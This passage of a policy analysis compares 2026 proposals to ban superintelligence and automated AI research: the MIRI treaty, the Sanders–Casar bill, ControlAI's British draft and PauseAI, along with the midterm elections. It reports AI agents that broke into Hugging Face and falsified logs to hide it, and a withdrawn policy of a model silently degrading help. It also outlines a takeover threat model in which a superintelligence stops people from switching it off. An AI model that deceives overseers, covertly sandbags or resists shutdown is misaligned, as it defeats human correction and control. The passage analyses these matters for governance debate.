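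The change has also been gradual, with no obvious point at which a regulator should have stepped in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and then had agents write entire files.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that researchers use the same terms for very different ambitions. It sorts the work by what the AI improves, from its own behavior in use to the research process, and by how involved humans remain. A law could use the same two scales and restrict only AI that improves the research process with little human involvement. But a company could comply by having someone approve each step without reading it.

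FLI hasn't settled on a definition. The declaration forbids only designs for *autonomous* self-improvement, which would allow almost any coding assistant and perhaps much more. Aguirre's September demand lacks that word and could cover the engineer's cheaper experiments. In November he warned about AI systems that "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors", so he probably means the narrower version. Specialists also doubt that a precise limit would work well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the researchers objected that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people worry about.

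In June 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limit, announcing that its model would silently give less help with some kinds of AI development. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of its traffic. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that would corrupt its answers to questions about designing AI chips. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Some of the anger was about the secrecy, which a public law would avoid. But the policy lasted only a short time even though it restricted customers' research and not Anthropic's own.

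A government that can't define self-improvement well enough to ban it could still restrict it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists other options, including close monitoring, limits on how much capability may increase in a month, and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. A monthly limit would apply to the result, so the government wouldn't have to distinguish one piece of code from another. But it would need a reliable measure of capability, and a company would learn that it had broken the limit only after building the system.

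### The midterm elections

FLI needs legislators to enact almost all of these demands, and in 2026 it campaigned for voters' support. It planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) claimed on FLI's behalf in *The pro-human movement is winning* that Republican and Democratic states alike had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and had rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley.

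The results partly support him. Voters elected Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California to the House of Representatives, and each had written a far-reaching state law on AI. An exit poll found that two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Darline Graham, a Republican whom the industry's allies had backed with millions of dollars, lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

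The spending groups' records are less favorable to FLI's claim. Public First, which supports stricter rules, had 10 winners out of 17 congressional candidates (59%). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had 41 out of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided. Neither figure measures public opinion well, since Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Rutinel and Wiener, who won two of the clearest victories for regulation, also had help from Public First, which is funded partly by the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive.

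Democrats also had a very good year generally. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans, but also national conditions that strongly disfavoured Republicans. Both spending groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election contests. In a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more said the same of corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement.

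Votes on data centres gave the clearest result. In 44 of the 45 local and state questions with complete counts, voters backed new restrictions or rejected new developments. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Campaigners had mostly talked about noise, electricity bills and the environment, so a vote against a data centre is poor evidence of support for a halt to self-improving AI. Such votes would also do little to bring about a halt, because companies can build elsewhere and can improve their algorithms without new buildings.

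Some politicians do want to restrict development itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Abdul El-Sayed, too, favors measures as strong as a pause. He was elected to the Senate in Michigan, one of the five states where FLI advertised. The Center for AI Safety noted that such views were mostly confined to the Democrats' progressive wing and said it was unclear whether they would gain broader support.

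## Whether a ban can be defined, verified and enforced: three drafts

FLI's 2025 statement is one sentence long, and no court or inspector could apply it as it stands. Others have since drafted law that would implement it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It quotes the statement and sets out a model treaty to show what such a prohibition "could look like in practice".

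In a bill his office drafted in March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited FLI's pause letter and its 2025 statement as reasons for a moratorium on new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In September he went further and proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The same month, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote that bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

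OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so Astra is a fair test of what each draft would cover.

### A limit on training compute

The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty limits training compute instead. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. The parties would presume that anyone who exceeded these limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence.

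Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low cap on computing operations because they expect better algorithms to get more out of each one. Aguirre's March 2025 cap was a thousand times higher.

OpenAI almost certainly could not have trained Astra under this treaty. GPT-4, which is over three years older, took about 20 times the permitted compute, and even gpt-oss-120B, a small model that OpenAI released for download in 2025, took about five times the limit. But OpenAI could go on selling Astra, because the treaty is meant to let people keep using existing models. It could also train Astra further within the 10²³ limit, with inspectors monitoring anything above 10²².

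This is the easiest of the three definitions to apply because it sets a numerical limit, but that number is a poor measure of danger. A very large model that only read medical scans would exceed the limit, and its developer would have to ask the treaty's technical body for an exemption. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker on the limitations of compute thresholds, but say that a full discussion of whether such thresholds are appropriate is beyond the scope of their paper. They in effect argue that all the alternatives are worse, which may be right.

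### Matching or exceeding people

Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition included AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the bill as first described would have banned much more than FLI's statement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban might have covered Astra.

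When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of their announcement. If a model beat people in 20 of 100 domains, equalled them in 40 and fell short in the rest, the first definition would probably cover it, since it matches or exceeds people in 60 domains. The second would not, because the model beats them in only 20.

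Astra might fall on either side of the new line, because nobody has listed the domains and the announcement doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. Aguirre found the same gap in the usual definition of AGI. A prosecutor would have a reasonable case if the standard were an average adult, but OpenAI would have a reasonable defence if it were the best specialist in each field. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government, which would be harder for a prosecutor to prove.

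The bill contains a second ban that could matter more. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar drew attention to its prohibition of AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide the break-in. If the capacity alone is enough, the ban covers Astra and nearly all its competitors. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, so he presumably has more than bare capacity in mind, and officials would have to decide how much deception the ban allows.

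### A threat to the state

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the group was circulating in draft by May 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with people. Sobel's bill keeps it, except that the version quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) has "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill also keeps the draft's other two aims, to restrict precursors and to seek an international agreement, but details such as the penalties may have changed.

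Nobody has shown that Astra could defeat the British army, so it would probably fall outside the main definition. But the list of verbs is broad, and a lawyer could argue that AI able to break into military networks can already "circumvent" the authorities. The definition has the advantage of naming the harm people fear. A brilliant mathematical system that poses no threat would stay legal, which answers Ball's complaint that a ban would catch his harmless "GPT-7". The definition's disadvantage is that the only conclusive test is to let a system try to defeat or circumvent the authorities.

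For that reason, most of the practical restrictions in the draft concern precursors. Ministers would have to list four skills that bring a system closer to superintelligence: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A skill would count only if the AI could use it independently, with human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" or otherwise too slight to amount to control. Anyone who set out to materially improve one of these skills in an AI would be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence.

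OpenAI's agents showed the first skill in July. Under the draft, a company could probably keep running a model that already has this skill, unless a minister ordered otherwise, but could not deliberately train the next model to be better at it. This would be awkward for security firms that train AI to break into their clients' networks so that the clients can repair the weak points. That training also improves the forbidden skill, and good intentions are no defence under the draft. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at hacking too, and the draft would require developers to identify and manage abilities that carry over in this way. Officials who took that duty literally could end up restricting ordinary progress in coding.

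The draft also makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, which comes closer to FLI's 2026 demand on self-improvement than the MIRI treaty's compute limits do. The offence depends on whether the AI acts with "material autonomy", which means that it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The engineer described earlier, who asks an assistant to invent 200 training methods, test them overnight and use the best, would break this rule if she went home and left the assistant to work alone. She would probably comply if she approved the list before the tests and the chosen method before its use. The draft's definition of the precursor skills excludes perfunctory human involvement, but this offence has no such exclusion, so she might comply even if she approved the list without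 reading it.

The British draft also covers only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical or organizational work happens there. OpenAI could train Astra's successor in America without breaking it. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not avoid the ban simply by renting computers abroad.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's treaty is the only one of the three drafts with a detailed plan for catching a government that cheats. The plan relies on frontier training needing thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers.

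States would first locate the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would compare sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers, and inspectors could demand to see a suspicious site. New chips would be easier to track, because officials could follow them from the factory, usually in Taiwan. Owners would then have to keep any large group of chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might do some of this checking and make inspections less frequent.

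Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show officials all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and check that it used only methods on an approved list. They could not take data away. Even so, a Chinese official could read an American company's training code, and either government could block a harmless project in the other's territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think each country needs to check for itself because neither would trust the other's word or a neutral body's.

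The authors argue that inspectors should look for old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. The arithmetic supports them. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% use, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, even if inspectors were watching millions of others.

### Sixteen chips

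Outside monitored facilities, the treaty allows groups of chips with a combined speed of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is meant to be high enough not to affect ordinary people and low enough to make a secret training run impractically slow.

At 40% of full speed, 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Somebody with half a million dollars could therefore break the reporting rule in that time without anyone noticing. The main prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times higher, which the same chips would take about five years to reach.

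A cheat could instead spread the work over many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million, which is little for a government. Together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single group, but they would probably take longer because chips in distant buildings exchange data slowly. If the groups worked on a task together, the treaty would treat them as one large cluster and require monitoring. It also limits the total memory in each group, partly to make distributed training harder. These rules make the scheme illegal and inefficient, but enforcing them still depends on someone detecting it.

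A different problem is that a government could expel the inspectors from a monitored data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could then finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, although matching the leading models would take a much larger run. The authors considered having states dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the use of existing AI. They are "optimistic" that good monitoring and a real willingness to act would be enough, but that depends heavily on how quickly other governments could respond.

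Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as evidence that governments have accepted numerical limits before. Foreign seismologists can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A training run is harder to identify this way, because a data centre answering customers' questions also gives off heat and uses electricity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they would work.

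The two national bills depend on more conventional oversight. The British draft would require major suppliers of compute to record who their customers are, how much compute they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. It would not cap the amount. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch or keep a copy of the tests, so that the developer couldn't train the next model to pass them. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier systems from development onward. Companies would have to submit plans before they began, but Sanders and Casar do not explain in their summary how the department would find a company that submitted none.

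### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits, as they would Aguirre's caps, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Aguirre cited a study of image recognition in which that compute fell 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year. Both figures are based on past progress, which AI could speed up. METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic. If it doubled the pace of research on algorithms, each year would bring two years of progress, and the compute needed for language models would fall ninefold a year.

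The table shows how many years would pass before a run within the treaty's limits could achieve what a much larger run could have achieved when the treaty began.

| Run under the treaty | Larger run that it would equal | At 2.5-fold a year | At threefold | At ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the most anyone may use | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of GPT-4's run | 3.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
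| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run | 6.8 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 10²² FLOP, the most anyone may use unmonitored | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11.8 years | 9.8 years | 4.9 years |

Even the slowest rate would defeat a treaty meant to last for decades. Officials could lower the limits in response. The draft lets the head of the technical body do so immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. At threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By then governments would be inspecting single chips, and eventually home computers. The authors doubt this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

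Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. A jump like that could make the limits unsafe before anyone had time to lower them.

MIRI's solution is to ban the research as well. States would forbid work that advances general AI or weakens verification, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" and are uncomfortable with this one. They think the ban is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the larger training runs they approve.

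The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher could work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it in runs too small for anyone to monitor. Inspectors would notice only if she used it in a larger run. Yet the authors are right that a compute limit without a research ban would fail within a few years, so anyone who wants the limit to last has to accept some version of the ban or find a substitute.

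The treaty may also be less adequate now than it was in November 2025, when the paper proposing it said the agreement would likely be sufficient "if implemented soon". It restricts how companies train AI but mostly leaves them free to run models they already have. The aim was to halt development before AI could substantially automate AI research, and the paper warned that after that point governments would need more invasive controls on running models too. If the models that now write most of the leading companies' code can also run much of the research, a ban enforced by interviewing human experts would miss much of that work.

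### Prison, dissolution and disruption

The two bills would set penalties for people and companies. The treaty would require each state to forbid the work within its borders, and it includes provisions for states that refuse.

| | MIRI treaty | Sanders–Casar Act | ControlAI's British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Each state must ban the work at home | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison, including for automated AI research; up to two years for concealing information |
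| Companies | As above | A "corporate death penalty" | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| The AI itself | Unauthorized runs must stop | A federal department supervises its destruction | Courts seize the models, data and equipment, and normally order their destruction |
| Other countries | Export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption | International agreements and export controls | A duty to seek an international agreement |

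A corporate death penalty would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders's office compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A prosecutor might hesitate to seek the dissolution of a company whose software runs hospitals and banks. The British fines are easier to use because a judge can adjust them. A company with a turnover of £10 billion would face a fine of up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the violation continued.

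These penalties apply to development, whether or not anyone is harmed. In September 2026, Aguirre instead proposed prosecuting executives when their systems caused significant harm. His approach would come too late if the first serious accident were an irreversible catastrophe, while the bills could send people to prison over a system that never hurt anybody.

The British draft includes the test of fault that Aguirre left out. Prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to develop superintelligence or acted with "reckless disregard" of the risk. But the draft makes recklessness fairly easy to prove. If someone's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial, then ask whether a reasonable expert would have gone ahead. Anyone who took part in a company's offence, even a junior engineer, would also be guilty unless they could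 prove that they did not intend it, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. To encourage honesty, ministers would have to create rules that protect people who report accidents.

The May draft also contains a drafting error that a court would struggle with. The draft makes it a crime to ignore the required precautions, but its penalties section refers to the wrong subsection, one about how often ministers should review their risk assessment. Read literally, the draft sets no fine for ignoring the precautions. The error is simple to correct, and Parliament would have plenty of chances to do so.

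MIRI's treaty would have to be enforced against governments, which can't be sent to prison. Members would control the export of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence built by an outsider to that of a large nuclear war, and write that the world must treat it accordingly. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and by Scher and colleagues' reasoning even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many.

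This threat of disruption resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expected between rivals. The treaty would give states more information and a process for settling disputes before they acted. But it could also commit them to attacking a project even when the intelligence about it was disputed, and a country that had never signed would feel no obligation to accept the attack.

### When a ban would end

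Neither bill includes FLI's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only until the new department had its rules and reviews in place. ControlAI's draft has no end date.

MIRI's treaty has conditions for ending, though the authors leave the details open. They suggest that researchers should first have spent years solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and should agree that their methods work. There should also be strong controls on misuse. The authors don't require public support, but they say world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. They expect this might take decades, and would rather the treaty last too long than expire too early.

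One of their suggested conditions is a "globally-monitored AI development project". Ball had predicted this, arguing that a conditional ban would end with some authorized institution building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates openings for authoritarian abuse, since officials would track researchers and concentrate chips in known places. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people at a private company would probably control superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. It would not reassure Ball, who doubts the danger and trusts governments less than companies. The British draft is stricter with the state in one respect. Its prohibitions also bind the Crown, so British ministers could not legally order the project themselves.

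The authors list further drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. The authors also admit that a secret state project could cause the treaty to fail. Leaders who suspected one might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

Some researchers think a much shorter pause would be enough, because AI could soon help solve the alignment problem. The authors answer that AI too weak to be dangerous might be unable to solve it, and AI strong enough to solve it might already be out of control. They allow that the plan could work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Nobody has tested either claim at the relevant level of ability, so a reader's judgment of the plan will depend on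 how much risk they accept.

### Reception in Washington

Sanders and Casar wrote their bill in response to the summer's accidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they listed cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems. They also accused the three companies of taking no "meaningful steps" to keep earlier promises to stop if they couldn't operate safely. That was a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each halted some training.

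Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree even on much weaker rules. Trump had told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

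Some people who share Sanders's fears also withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt as much as Sanders does, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their estimate supports the objection, since it implies that an American ban would mostly provide time for negotiations. The bill directs the government to pursue agreements abroad, but it would require American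 companies to stop first, and China might see less reason to sign once its main rival had stopped. On the other hand, a government that had restrained its own companies could ask others to do the same without looking as though it only wanted to protect its lead.

### Reception in Westminster

Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as everyone else, so no country could wield it as a weapon. He therefore wanted Britain to ban it at home and try to negotiate a ban abroad. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back his bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

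Without that backing, the bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MPs often use them to draw attention to a problem. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's first full debate but described much further progress as unlikely.

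In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But ministers have been slow to turn that concern into law, and they rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off AI in an emergency. Sobel, the bill's main parliamentary supporter, had proposed the power in an amendment that used a second definition of superintelligence, covering AI that can "escape human oversight" and "upend international stability", among other things (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go or which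 risks they should address.

A House of Commons committee on business and science has offered ministers an alternative. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and block the release of a system. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. The committee found that companies now set their own safety thresholds and judge whether they have met them. The regulator could stop a dangerous training run without first proving that it would produce superintelligence. But companies could continue whenever ministers thought the risk acceptable, a decision that Sobel's bill would not leave to ministers.

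## How the demands compare with those of PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

MIRI and ControlAI, which drafted the treaty and the British bill, also run their own campaigns. So does PauseAI, a protest movement. It took its name from FLI's 2023 letter, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). All three groups agree with FLI that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence, but they disagree about what else has to stop and how soon.

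### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, the group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and a year later coordinated protests in thirteen countries. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a march of hundreds in November 2026, where several protesters said they were marching because of the risk of human extinction. PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, also lobbies Congress.

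PauseAI (2025) wants "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Four months earlier its threshold was GPT-4, as FLI's was in 2023, but PauseAI defined it with figures, which FLI never did. PauseAI (2024) counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had over 10¹² parameters (a model's adjustable values), took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to outperform GPT-4. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is twice that FLOP figure, so the rule would have stopped some weaker models too. The newer wording will not go out of date as quickly, but a company can't tell from it alone whether its next model would count.

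PauseAI's proposed pause is "temporary" only if somebody solves the safety problem. The group wrote in 2024 that the problem might be unsolvable, in which case governments should never allow the paused training. In practice, this is a prohibition that could be lifted under conditions close to FLI's, but PauseAI applies them to the next generation of ordinary products, while FLI applies them to superintelligence.

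PauseAI wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve large training runs, and PauseAI gave 1 billion parameters as an example of "large". By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text. If a developer used 20 pieces of text per parameter, training a model of that size would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 chip at 40% of full speed completes in about three and a half days. A student training such a model on a single rented chip would therefore need the agency's permission. MIRI's treaty requires approval only for runs starting at about 80 times that size.

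### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti founded and still runs ControlAI. The group works mainly through legislators, and its American arm is a type of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claimed that by August 2026 the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and had the support of more than 125 in Britain. That support was for a campaign on extinction risk, which commits a politician to less than backing a bill does. Only just over 70 MPs and peers backed ControlAI's bill in September.

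ControlAI calls for "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". It argues that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that everyone could die if anyone builds it anywhere. But in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says he does not oppose AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness.

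Miotti also defines superintelligence differently from FLI. He describes it as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". On that definition the ban would never need lifting, because a system that people could control would not be superintelligence. FLI defines superintelligence by ability alone, so it has to say when a safe version would become legal. Miotti's definition raises a harder problem, because a regulator would have to judge whether people could control a system before anyone had built it.

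The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), is less final than its bill. In the first of three phases, governments would try to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing the ban. In the third, researchers would work towards powerful AI that people can control.

### MIRI

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI, to speed up the development of AI. He soon began to worry about what AI would do, and MIRI spent most of the next two decades on the technical problem of making it safe. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public argument.

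Abecassis, who works on MIRI's governance team, says MIRI wants "an immediate and decisive halt to pushing the frontier of general AI capabilities". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a seminar talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) spoke of pausing AI development and stopping superintelligence. Pausing AI development goes beyond FLI's statement.

The fullest account of MIRI's reasoning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They start with how companies make AI. An automated process adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can debug those numbers as they would a program.

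Training also rewards what a model does, so the model can end up with aims that merely happen to produce the right behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims might likewise satisfy them in ways its makers never wanted. It would have uses for the energy and materials people need to live, and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If it were much more capable than its opponents, it would win, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

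Few AI researchers would dispute the first step. The later steps depend on two claims that are hard to test: that almost any error in a superintelligence's aims would be fatal, and that safety methods that work on weaker systems would fail on a superintelligence. Ball thinks a deadly takeover is very unlikely, so he clearly doubts at least one of these claims.

But the case for the treaty does not depend on the book's conclusion. Scher and colleagues claim only that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed" and that this is reason enough for their policy. They add that people who are not worried about alignment may have other reasons to support a halt. Someone who thinks the book overconfident could still support MIRI's treaty, although its restrictions are easier to justify if extinction is likely than if it is only possible.

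### One training run under four sets of rules

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of what was used to train Grok 4. PauseAI's 2024 proposal and MIRI's would both forbid the run, which is ten times PauseAI's limit and a hundred times MIRI's. ControlAI's draft would probably allow it if the company was not trying to improve one of the listed precursor skills and did not leave the research to AI. FLI's 2025 statement would also allow it, unless the company was close to superintelligence. Under Aguirre's demands of September 2026, the company would first need a licence, which it could get only by guaranteeing that the model was controllable and safe.

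| | FLI | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must AGI stop, or only superintelligence? | Only superintelligence in the 2025 statement; Aguirre opposes AGI too | AGI too | Only superintelligence, plus skills and research that lead to it | AGI too, before it can automate AI research |
| Does frontier training stop now? | Not under the statement; under the 2026 demands, unless the company can guarantee safety | Yes | No, apart from work on those skills | Yes |
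| What would end the halt? | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Guaranteed safety and democratic control; possibly nothing | No condition in the bill; 20 years is the first target in *A Narrow Path* | Years of progress on alignment that researchers accept, and controls on misuse |
| Is extinction the main argument? | One among several | Yes, with others in support | Yes | Yes |

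The differences in the last row affect who can join. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the dangers in FLI's statement as economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and potential extinction. Bannon could sign because of the economic upheaval. ControlAI puts extinction in the title of its website, so a politician who thinks the idea far-fetched has less reason to listen, but one who accepts it will not be satisfied with a law on chatbots. FLI's leaders differ less from the other groups than the table suggests. Tegmark, for example, is nearly as pessimistic as MIRI about keeping control of superintelligence without regulation.

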